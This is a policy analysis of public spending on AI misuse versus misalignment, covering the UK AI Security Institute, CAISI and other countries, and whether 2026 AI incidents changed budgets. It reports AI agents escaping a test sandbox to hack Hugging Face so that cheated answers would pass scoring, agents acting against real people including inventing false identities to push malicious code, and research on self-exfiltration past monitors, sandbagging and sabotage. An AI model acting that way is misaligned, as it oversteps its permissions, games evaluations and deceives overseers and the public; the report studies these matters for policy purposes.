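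The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six kinds of risk. Three are misuse: hacking, other crime, and "dual-use science", meaning scientific skills that could help someone make a weapon as well as a medicine. A fourth, autonomous systems, is mostly about misalignment, though the institute's definition includes misuse that escalates out of control. The remaining two are AI's influence on people's opinions and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

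AISI's website, by contrast, gives seven examples of research areas. Two are about misuse (hacking and the safeguards that prevent misuse) and three are about misalignment (alignment, control and autonomy). By number of headings, misuse leads by three to one in the agenda, while misalignment leads by three to two on the website. Neither count shows how many people work under each heading.

The agenda is more useful where it describes the work itself. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills. It also had 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. In one, the model had to smuggle out a copy of an AI model while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring system noticing. AISI planned to study whether models deliberately underperform when they detect a test, and whether they would sabotage research meant to make them safer.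 It published these large and specific plans for work on misalignment three months after ministers renamed the institute to stress security.

The AI Security Institute's blog is a longer record. It published 41 posts between 2 February and 26 October 2026, and an outsider can sort them using their titles and summaries.

| Subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Misuse: cyber attack and defence | 8 |
| Misuse: biology | 2 |
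| Misuse: fraud and cybercrime | 1 |
| Misuse: breaking models' safeguards | 1 |
| Misalignment and control | 10 |
| Testing methods, partnerships, influence on people and other subjects | 19 |

Misuse accounts for 12 posts and misalignment for 10. Four other posts are borderline, such as one on a study of what AI agents inside a closed test environment could learn about the people testing them. Including these four would make the totals 14 and 12.

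If AISI's £360 million followed the same 12-to-10 split, misuse would get about £196 million and misalignment about £164 million. Britain's totals would then be £515 million for misuse and £204 million for misalignment, or about £2.50 for every £1. This estimate is rough because posts are a poor measure of spending.

Posts differ widely in cost. In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute describes a study of how AI persuades people that had more than 76,000 participants. That study counts as one publication, and so does a short announcement of a partnership. Suppose a cyber team of 30 people costs £6 million a year and publishes three long reports, while an alignment team of 10 people costs £2 million and publishes nine short ones. Alignment would have three times as many publications as cyber but a third of the money.

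Secrecy also distorts the count, since the two posts on biology probably understate what AISI spends on biological and chemical weapons. AISI writes in its agenda that its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and it leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science altogether. It has a team dedicated to biological and chemical weapons and was seeking engineers and scientists for it in *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*.

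A single experiment can also serve both purposes. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber tests, and it later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Tests meant to measure what hackers could do with a model had produced some of the institute's most important evidence on misalignment. The cost of such a test cannot be divided between the two risks, even with complete accounts.

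Job adverts show how AISI organises its staff, but seldom how many people work in each team. *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, an AISI advert, describes the group that attacks and stress-tests models as having three sub-teams, one of which studies misalignment. An institute may advertise a post because a team is growing or because somebody left, so the number of adverts would be no better a guide to spending than the number of posts.

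Grants are the closest evidence of actual spending, and they favour misalignment. In March 2025 AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with up to £200,000 per project. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* emphasised misuse but also included human oversight of AI systems. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the four subjects as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, so two of the four concern misalignment. An earlier scheme, on risks to society, made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. The Alignment Project adds £27 million, all of it for alignment, which is three-quarters of the three schemes' total of about £36 million.

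Part of that £36 million came from companies and philanthropies. The grants may also lean towards alignment because universities can study it without security clearance, while AISI keeps most work on weapons in-house. The grants and publications suggest that AISI divides its effort fairly evenly between misuse and misalignment, and do not support the idea that 78% of its budget goes to misalignment.

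The balance may be changing. AISI's directors told Burnham in November that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript Byrne published. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. AISI could shift some of its mixed funding towards control without asking for a new budget line, and outsiders would see no change in the accounts.

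### How CAISI divides its work

CAISI, the American centre, has given control much less attention. In its March presentation, NIST listed five aims for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping people deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None mentions alignment or loss of control.

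Besides evaluating Chinese models and checking for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, CAISI measures general skills such as programming and mathematics, and tests how well AI agents resist attack. Much of the work on agents concerns hijacking, a form of misuse in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. To test such attacks, CAISI built a replica of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files.

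Two CAISI projects come closer to misalignment. It published research on how agents cheat on tests to get higher scores. It also asked for views on agent security, including ways to limit and monitor what agents can access, and received about 400 submissions.

Under the rule, CAISI's 2026 budget of up to $10 million is a mixed line, so the share for misalignment could be anywhere from none to all of it. The centre's list of work suggests the real share was small, but the list dates from before its changes of leadership, so it may no longer describe what the staff do.

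### Why accidents need separate treatment

Most public spending on ordinary AI failures is outside AI budgets. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether medical devices that use AI are safe enough to sell, and has authorised more than a thousand of them. Manufacturers' fees cover part of the cost of its reviews. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of crashes that involve automated driving systems. Congress funds both agencies to protect patients and road users, whether or not AI is involved.

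A hypothetical medical regulator spends £60 million a year reviewing devices, a tenth of which use AI. If these cost as much to review as the others, the regulator spends £6 million a year on preventing AI accidents. Hospitals that test transcription software and transport authorities that inspect driverless trains add to this spending. None of it would appear in a search for AI safety spending, though the total could easily exceed a country's spending on misalignment.

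Some mixed budget lines also fund work on accidents. AISI's work on societal resilience, which began in 2025, covers harm to health from unreliable AI output, overreliance on AI, and instability in markets where many AI agents interact. A draft NIST guide for companies deals with "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy that can follow when conditions change after training. The money AISI spends on these subjects goes to neither misuse nor misalignment, so both totals are likely to be below their upper limits.

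A government could be worried about AI accidents even if its AI budget has no line for them. Governments have regulated medicines, aircraft and cars for decades, and they may see no need for a new AI programme when an existing inspector can do the job. No existing inspector covers misalignment, so any spending on it has to appear as a new item.

### The countries side by side

The table applies the same rule to the identifiable safety and security lines in each country's AI spending. The EU tender's lot on harmful manipulation counts as mixed because either a person or an AI system may be doing the manipulating.

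| Lines counted | Period and stage | Names misuse | Names misalignment | Mixed | Misuse money per unit of misalignment money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: October 2026 package | No stated period; announced | £319m | £40m | £120m | 2 to 11 |
| UK: package plus AISI settlement | Assumed 2026–2030; announced and planned | £319m | £40m | £360m | 0.8 to 17 |
| EU: AI Office tender | No stated period; tendered in 2025 | €3.8m | €1.8m | €3.48m | 0.7 to 4 |
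| US: CAISI | Fiscal 2026; appropriation | None | None | Up to $10m | Any ratio |
| Canada: safety institute | Five years from 2024–25, plus 2026 money with no stated period; enacted and announced | None | None | C$100m | Any ratio |
| India: Safe & Trusted AI | Five years from 2024; planned | None | None | ₹20.46 crore | Any ratio |
| Japan: trustworthiness | Fiscal 2025 supplementary and fiscal 2026 main budgets | None | None | ¥25.1bn | Any ratio |
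| South Korea: AI security model | 2027; proposed | ₩70bn | None | Safety institute, no figure | Unknown |
| China | No usable figures | – | – | – | Unknown |

Britain's October 2026 package gives misuse at least twice as much as misalignment, and this is the only comparison between the two risks that holds across its whole range. The larger British total very probably favours misuse too, but that conclusion depends on the evidence about AISI's work. The EU tender could favour either risk. The figures alone are not enough to rank the two risks for CAISI or for the Canadian, Indian and Japanese budget lines. South Korea has a figure for defence against hackers and none for control, but an institute with an unknown budget could change the balance.

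Some comparisons between countries are firmer. Britain's £40 million for rogue agents is more than the EU tender or India's safety line could provide for misalignment, even if all their mixed funding went to it. The comparison with CAISI depends on how long the British money has to last. CAISI's $10 million a year is about £7.5 million, so CAISI could in theory spend more per year on misalignment if the £40 million has to last longer than about five years. Canada's C$100 million and Japan's ¥25.1 billion are both worth more than £40 million, so Britain's lead over those two countries is unproven.

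The table leaves out general cyber defence because agencies such as CISA don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others. Including it would put misuse far ahead in the United States, where the smaller of the two cuts proposed for CISA is 36 times CAISI's 2026 budget. But most cyber defence spending is a response to a fear of hackers that is much older than today's AI.

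## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change the budgets?

If governments pay to reduce the dangers they perceive, they should spend more when new evidence of a danger appears. The summer of 2026 allows a rough test, because a widely reported AI failure occurred on known dates and several governments set budgets in the months before and after.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents built on them escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the core of the attack to 8–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

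METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers to the test, as journalists had mostly assumed. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly, and they wanted to trick the scoring into accepting those answers. The break-in was therefore both an accident and a case of misalignment, but not misuse.

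Other cases followed within days. AISI found on 28 July that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and later disclosed this in its *Incident Report*. Anthropic said on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests.

### What officials called it

Some officials described the July break-in as a security failure. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI about "several cybersecurity incidents" and blamed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". Sandboxing means isolating software so that it can't affect anything outside, so he was describing an accident, though in security terms. A British minister spoke of "material national security risks", according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*.

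Others talked about control. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into what he called "AI models going rogue" and described OpenAI's handling of the test as "reckless", according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote that the agents had "escaped the test limits". In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked the AI minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

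The two descriptions often appeared together. In a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee complained that the models "overcame controls" and that OpenAI had failed to notice. They then turned to a different problem, the limits of guardrails against misuse. Senior officials in Brussels responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. But when the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models two days later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentioned public concern about both cybersecurity and "AI acting outside human control".

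*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who rejected the word "rogue" for the agent. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said. He thought it had simply cheated. His objection is fair if "rogue" implies malice or rebellion, but an agent can be misaligned without either, like the customer-service agent that closes complaints without solving them.

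The label given to the July events affects which spending looks like a response. An official who saw them as a security breach would fund network defences, while one who saw them as a loss of control would fund alignment research or ways to shut agents down. Because officials saw them as both, almost any new money for AI security could count as a response, which makes the test of whether the events changed budgets too easy to pass.

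### Budget decisions before and after July

| Date (2026) | Decision or event | Identifiable money for AI dangers |
|---|---|---|
| April | US request for 2027 | About $17m more for CAISI; a cut of $360m or $707m for CISA |
| 13 May | House committee approves its 2027 bill | No separate figure for CAISI |
| 4 June | Canada's AI strategy | C$50m more for the safety institute |
| 25 June | House Science Committee backs the CAISI bill | None; the bill would authorise $20m a year |
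| **8–21 July** | **Break-in at Hugging Face, then OpenAI's admission** | – |
| 23 July | House members introduce the "kill switch" bill | None |
| August | Japan's Cabinet Office request for fiscal 2027 | Model evaluation, as an unstated part of a ¥100.9bn item |
| 1 September | South Korea's 2027 budget proposal | ₩70bn for an AI security model |
| 24–28 October | UK package and Budget | £319m against misuse, £120m for AISI, £40m for the unit on rogue agents |
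| 12 November | Senate committee's 2027 draft | $414.2m for export controls; no separate figure for CAISI |
| November | Canada's budget | C$176.3m over five years for an online regulator |

Several of the largest increases for safety institutes came before the break-in. Japan had voted its institute 23 times its earlier supplementary funding by the start of the year, the White House had asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by about 170%, and Canada had doubled the total promised to its institute. Britain was the only one of the four to announce an increase after July, and its 50% rise in AISI's settlement was proportionally the smallest. Since governments were already increasing this funding, Britain might have raised AISI's settlement without the break-in.

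The White House and the House committee settled their figures before July, so those figures can't reflect the incidents. The Senate draft is stamped 12 November, but its first page is still dated June 2026 with the day left blank, which suggests that the Senate Appropriations Committee had planned to finish it before the agents attacked anyone. The main themes of the committee majority's summary are jobs and exports, crime and drug cartels, and science and space. The large increase for export controls follows a request the administration made in April.

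South Korea's proposal came six weeks after OpenAI's admission, which is too little time to design a programme from scratch. The ₩70 billion is for defence against cyber threats in general. Canada's regulator will mostly deal with privacy and social media.

Britain is therefore the one government whose new spending closely resembles a response to the incidents. It announced the unit for rogue agents 99 days after OpenAI's admission, and the unit's purpose closely matches what happened in July. Ministers' language also changed. In March, Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of losing control was "taken seriously by many experts", and that the government would legislate only if there was evidence of serious gaps. By October the Cabinet Office was considering how to bring the risk into the law on essential services.

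### What the British money would have done in July

The new unit would probably have detected the agents only after they had entered someone else's systems, because the failures happened inside OpenAI, a private company whose monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, which suggests that a public unit with good contacts among potential victims could still shorten an attack.

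AISI's account of its own incident is more useful for judging what prevention would cost. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to treat the problem as unsolvable within the rules. But agents also exceeded their limits when the instructions were correct, so fixing the instructions would not have been enough. AISI is tightening its network controls, adding live monitoring and checking that tasks are solvable. These changes take engineers' time and some equipment, which a laboratory can pay for from its ordinary budget.

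Part of the £120 million for AISI could pay for this and for research into why agents behave as they do. The £154 million for cyber defence and public services would help organisations resist any kind of intruder. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

These three parts of the October package, with the £40 million unit, come to £314 million, or 46% of the £685 million total. The unit, whose purpose fits the failure most closely, accounts for 6%. The £165 million for biosecurity, the largest single item, and the £206 million for industry, skills and economic research were unrelated to the summer's events.

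A new unit may not be able to use more than £40 million at first, so its small share of the package doesn't prove a weak reaction to the break-in. But the break-in can't explain why ministers gave biosecurity four times as much. It probably influenced one new item in a package that ministers had other reasons to fund.

### Bills that provide no money

Members of Congress reacted to the July incidents mainly by proposing rules. The two most important bills show that little can be inferred from a bill's date or the sum in it.

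The first is Obernolte's bill, which would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House Science Committee voted for the bill 13 days before the main part of the attack.

As with any authorisation, CAISI's actual funding would still depend on each year's appropriation. If Obernolte's bill became law and appropriators gave CAISI $12 million for 2027, it would have $8 million less than the bill authorised.

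An authorisation is not always necessary either. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on CAISI in 2026, although no law had established the centre by name. The administration's request of $27 million or $28 million for 2027 is higher than the $20 million in the bill. The bill would therefore give CAISI a more secure legal position, and perhaps a better argument in future budget negotiations, but no money.

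A broader House draft, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June, also predates the break-in. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. Some legislators were therefore already worried before July about losing control of AI models, even in testing and internal use.

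The second bill looks more like a reaction. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep a way to shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

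But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible for the break-in. Lieu's office had evidently drafted it with other events in mind. The break-in may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill and how much attention it received. In August, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) published his argument that further hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year.

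It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the break-in. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which is closer to the usual meaning of misalignment. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applied because the agents were taking a test. The government could answer that the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that this environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet.

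The bill does not authorise any spending either. It would give the work to CISA, the cybersecurity agency whose budget the administration wants to cut. CISA would have to write rules within 90 days, investigate companies, and check by audit or inspection that they had obeyed its orders. If Congress passed both the bill and the cuts, CISA would have a new duty concerning loss of control and less money overall.

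Six House members from both parties proposed a third approach that July, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Under their bill, auditors accredited by the Commerce Department would check the most powerful models. If AI companies paid for these audits, as they do for financial audits, the public cost would be small.

### The anthrax letters and biodefence spending

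The United States has responded to a frightening event with money before. In a clear case of biological misuse in September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and sickening 17 others.

Officials announced the first anthrax case on 4 October 2001, and 14 weeks later, on 10 January 2002, President George W. Bush signed a law with about $2.9 billion for defence against bioterrorism. By 27 October 2026, 14 weeks after OpenAI's admission and the day before the British Budget, Congress had not voted any new money in response to the break-in.

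Schuler (2004), in *Billions for Biodefense*, added up civilian biodefence spending across the federal government, and Franco and Sell (2012) continued the series in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2012–FY2013*. Their approximate figures, in the prices of the time, are these:

| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.4bn | Funded |
| 2002 to 2004 | $14.1bn, an average of $4.7bn a year | Funded |
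| 2005 | $7.6bn | Request |
| 2013 | $5.5bn | Request |

Average biodefence spending in the three years after the anthrax letters was more than eleven times the 2001 level. The 2005 budget request exaggerates the growth, because about $2.5 billion of it was for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs over several years. Without BioShield, the request was about $5.1 billion. Research funding took longer to grow than the total. Biodefence funding at the National Institutes of Health, which pays for most American medical research, was about $50 million in 2001 and did not exceed $1.5 billion until 2003.

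Most of the increase lasted. The 2013 request was still about 13 times the 2001 figure, or roughly ten times after inflation. This fits the pattern of sudden change followed by stability that Baumgartner and Jones described. But by then about 90% of the money went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as research on infectious diseases and hospital preparedness. And federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to $675 million in 2019, a cut of about half after inflation.

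The money also covered much more than the kind of attack that had occurred. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He had died before prosecutors could charge him. A response aimed only at that failure would have concentrated on screening and supervising people who work with dangerous microbes. Congress instead paid mainly for vaccines, research and public health, which suited a fear of foreign terrorists. Critics such as the biologist Richard Ebright argued that the expansion gave more people access to dangerous microbes. The British package is similarly mismatched, since the summer's failures happened in laboratories and most of the security money is for threats from outside them.

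The comparison suggests that a legislature can find billions of dollars within months, and that a new level of spending can last for more than a decade even as its purposes broaden. It is much weaker evidence of how governments respond to misalignment. The anthrax letters killed people and came a week after the attacks of 11 September, so no one can separate the effects of the two on the budget. Nobody is known to have died in the incidents of July 2026, and there was a company to blame. When the attacker is unknown, the state has to pay for defence itself, but when a named company's product causes the harm, legislators can order the company to fix it. The letters to OpenAI and the kill switch bill both took that approach.

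### Other causes, and later tests

Four months is a short time for a budget to change, and the British package is the only large one that ministers clearly completed after the event. One case is weak support for a general rule, and Britain's change of prime minister and chancellor that year may also have affected the package.

AI's growing skill at hacking is another possible cause. In early June, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, which Roll Call described as concerned with cyber security. A finance minister who had read only about criminals using such models would also have had good reason to pay for network defences and more testing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, experts thought the break-in illustrated two dangers, the loss of control over advanced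 systems and the use of models for cyberattacks. The £40 million unit is the only new budget line that is hard to explain by a fear of hackers alone.

It is too early to tell whether the incidents changed American budgets. The final 2027 spending law could provide the first evidence. A CAISI share well above $28 million would suggest that Congress had reconsidered after July, while a share close to the April request would be consistent with no reaction. The president's request for 2028, due in early 2027, will be the first that officials have drafted entirely since the break-in.

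## Why might a feared risk get little money?

When Burnham warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of AI, he announced no new money to prevent it. Ministers may not believe the danger is large or near. They may also expect AI companies to deal with it, prefer laws to spending, have no agency to give the money to, see little worth funding, or spend money that outsiders can't trace. If any of these explanations is true, there should be some evidence for it besides a small budget line.

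### A small or distant danger

Britain publishes a National Risk Register, which scores dangers to the country by likelihood and impact. If ministers thought that losing control of AI was unlikely or far off, the register would probably omit it or give it a low score. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied in writing that the science department's separate register of AI risks already included them. He didn't promise to add them to the national one.

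The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register was out by 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Defence Online (2026) reported that the register has seven new risks, including cyberattacks on the water supply and interference in the democratic process. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) mentions AI as an aid to hackers and as a long-term challenge, like climate change. None of the new risks the guide describes is an AI system escaping control.

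This omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how officials compile the register. They estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over the next five years, and of a deliberate attack over the next two. For each risk they imagine a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. The register can therefore omit a danger that officials expect in ten years, or consider enormous but very unlikely, even if it worries them greatly. It is also unclear which timescale would apply to a rogue AI agent, which behaves like an attacker although no person intends the attack.

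Officials assess long-term challenges separately. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them, and AI is one of four under technology and cyber security. It uses a different method, so readers can't use the two documents to compare the government's concern about AI with its concern about a risk such as a pandemic. The government thinks a pandemic has a 5–25% chance of happening and would be catastrophic.

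Recent incidents may also have caused too little harm to count as national emergencies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls the mildest cases of loss of control "deviations", which cause some harm but less than the economic threshold that American officials use to define a national-level event. The break-ins of summer 2026 were probably deviations, so a register of national emergencies would leave them out even if officials saw them as warnings of something worse.

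American intelligence agencies have identified loss of control over AI as a danger but have not ranked it. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, presented their annual threat assessment to senators in March as director of national intelligence. She said it was critical that humans remain in control of AI, including machines that might act against Americans' interests by themselves. But this was one sentence in a long statement that otherwise treated AI mainly as a tool for hackers and armies and a field of competition with China. In October, the president's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The White House had sent Congress its 2027 budget request six months earlier, so the administration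 set its budget without that assessment.

Ministers also hear more precise warnings about misuse than about control. The Straits Times reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AISI's directors could not give him similar figures about control. They wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", but they were still "highly uncertain" whether capabilities would outrun oversight. A minister who feared both dangers equally might still fund protection against cyberattacks first, because that warning came with a date.

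Low concern is a good explanation for budgets settled before the summer of 2026, because few senior politicians were talking about losing control of AI until then. It explains Britain's position since then less well, unless Burnham was exaggerating. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office in July, and budgets take longer than that to change.

### The companies' problem

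A government might worry about misaligned AI and still think that the companies building it should pay to fix the problem. British ministers have come close to this position. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested more than 30 models in close collaboration with AI companies, and that "we think this is the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Trump was more explicit when he asked for "tremendous self-policing".

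Misuse gets more money, perhaps because defending against it requires public spending. OpenAI can change how its agents behave without public money, but it can't replace a hospital's old computers.

But the companies would have to be doing the work, and there is little evidence of how much they do. The leading ones don't publish what they spend on alignment. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If the flight carried 300 people and each cost £500,000 a year in pay and overheads, their employers would spend £150 million a year, more than twice the £63 million or so that Britain, Canada and the EU have explicitly set aside for misalignment over several years.

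That estimate could be far too low or too high. It leaves out computing, which accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to a finding by the research group Epoch AI cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how companies might divide their computing power. But many safety staff work on filters against misuse, not on alignment. Promises are also a poor guide to spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence alignment, and it dissolved the team less than a year later.

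Philanthropists publish more about their giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026, figures it describes as often best guesses. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The table compares these figures with older estimates and British public money, converted at about $1.33 to the pound.

| Funder | What the money is for | Period | Amount |
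|---|---|---|---|
| Donors in the effective altruism movement | AI safety | 2019 | About $40m |
| Open Philanthropy | Technical alignment and oversight | 2024 | About $12m |
| 11 funders together | AI safety, broadly defined | 2025 | About $550m |
| The same funders | AI safety, broadly defined | 2026, expected | About $1.8bn |
| AISI | All its work | 2025–26 | £66m (about $88m) |
| Public share of the Alignment Project | Alignment | Grants announced February 2026 | At most £21.4m (about $28m) |

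The 2019 estimate comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* and the 2024 figure from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The two totals for the 11 funders may count some money twice, because some of those funders give to each other.

Whether governments or philanthropists spend more depends on what counts as AI safety work. *A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This is plausible for technical alignment, where the public share of Britain's fund could be more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave in 2024. But the 11 philanthropic funders gave about six times AISI's budget in 2025. Their total includes policy campaigns, training and, for some funders, work on biosecurity or AI welfare, so it can't be compared directly with the £63 million of public money for work on misalignment.

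If governments were leaving alignment to private funders, they might withdraw as private money grew. In 2026 the 11 funders expected to triple their giving and AISI said it was unlikely to run another alignment programme that year, which fits this explanation. But AISI's total budget also rose, and OpenAI and Microsoft donated to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI, a public institute, had set up because it thought private research was not enough.

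A government may spend little on AI safety because it sees safety as the companies' job, but that doesn't make it likely that the companies will do all of the work. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, so companies will do the alignment research that has a commercial use. Nobody will pay extra for proof that next year's model won't resist being switched off, and a company that spends heavily on finding out may fall behind one that doesn't.

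### Rules instead of money

Like the EU's AI Act, some American state laws make companies pay for safety. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developers' control. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

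When a government regulates AI developers, it mostly pays for staff to read their reports and, occasionally, for lawyers. Ten officials at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, even if developers spent hundreds of millions of dollars complying.

Rules don't seem to be replacing money, because governments with strict rules don't consistently spend less on misalignment than governments with weak ones. The EU has the strictest rules and one of the few public budget lines anywhere that mentions loss of control. Britain has no binding law on frontier models and spends the most. India has no comparable law and spends almost nothing. The American federal government has neither a law on frontier models nor a budget line for alignment, although the state laws may have reduced the pressure for both.

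Britain also uses both regulation and funding to counter misuse. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will toughen requirements for British hospitals, energy companies and data centres, and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The government put new money into cyber defence in the same year. Regulation evidently didn't stop it from funding protection against hackers, so regulation alone can't explain why it spent less on protection against misaligned AI.

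Rules are better suited to the risks from AI companies than to hacking. Hackers already break the law, and foreign criminals won't file incident reports with California. An AI company is easy to find, has lawyers and has a great deal to lose, so a legislature can expect it to comply. Campaigners seem to agree. In September 2026 ARI and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, and for mandatory independent audits, but not for a sum of money. Earlier that year ARI had asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget, so it sees money as useful too, but the summer's incidents led it to ask for rules.

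Regulation explains low public spending well in the EU, where the law moves costs from the public to companies, but poorly in Canada, India and Japan, which have neither strict rules on control nor much public money for it.

### A risk without a ministry

Many agencies already work against hackers and diseases, with staff, buildings, contracts and ministers who argue for them in budget negotiations. Defence Online reported that the British government is putting £1.83 billion into a network of National Biosecurity Centres and about £1 billion into health protection measures under its pandemic plan. The £165 million for AI and biosecurity in the October Budget equals about 6% of those two sums combined. Officials didn't have to persuade the Treasury that a new kind of danger existed, because they could describe AI as a reason to add to a programme that ministers had backed for years.

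Misalignment may get little money because nobody's career depends on arguing for research into whether a future model will deceive its makers. Ministers have tended to divide AI among existing bodies, and one told the House of Lords that expert regulators would oversee it, informed by AISI's findings (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). A regulator of medicines or banks will look at AI in medicine or banking.

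Governments have tended to fund work on a risk once an institution is responsible for it. Britain's AISI has an alignment team and created the Alignment Project, and Britain has more money explicitly for misalignment than any other government. In the United States, according to Hashim and Irwin, the Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting. A defence department can take on such work quickly, but its staff are likely to treat it as a security problem because that is what they know.

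Having an established agency doesn't guarantee money, however. CISA has defended American networks for years, but the White House asked Congress to cut its budget while seeking more for CAISI, which is much smaller and newer. Governments also create agencies in response to fear. Britain founded its AI institute in 2023 partly out of concern about controlling AI. A lack of agencies may therefore be a sign that ministers weren't worried a few years ago, though they could be worried now.

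A feared risk can get little money when a government's fears change faster than its departments. Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI could give the subject an advocate at the top of government before the next Spending Review. If spending on control then rose without any new evidence of danger, that would suggest the lack of an advocate had been holding spending back.

### Cheap work and scarce researchers

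Alignment research may get little money because it costs little to do. A computing centre needs chips, land and electricity, while a team of ten mathematicians needs salaries and some computing time. This difference explains much of why computing gets a hundred times as much as safety in some budgets. It explains less of the funding gap between misalignment and misuse, since testing a model for dangerous biology also takes a small team.

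There may also be too few qualified researchers to spend more money well. Nobody has a firm count of them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* attempts one, but for some organisations it relies on guesses about what share of the staff worked on safety.

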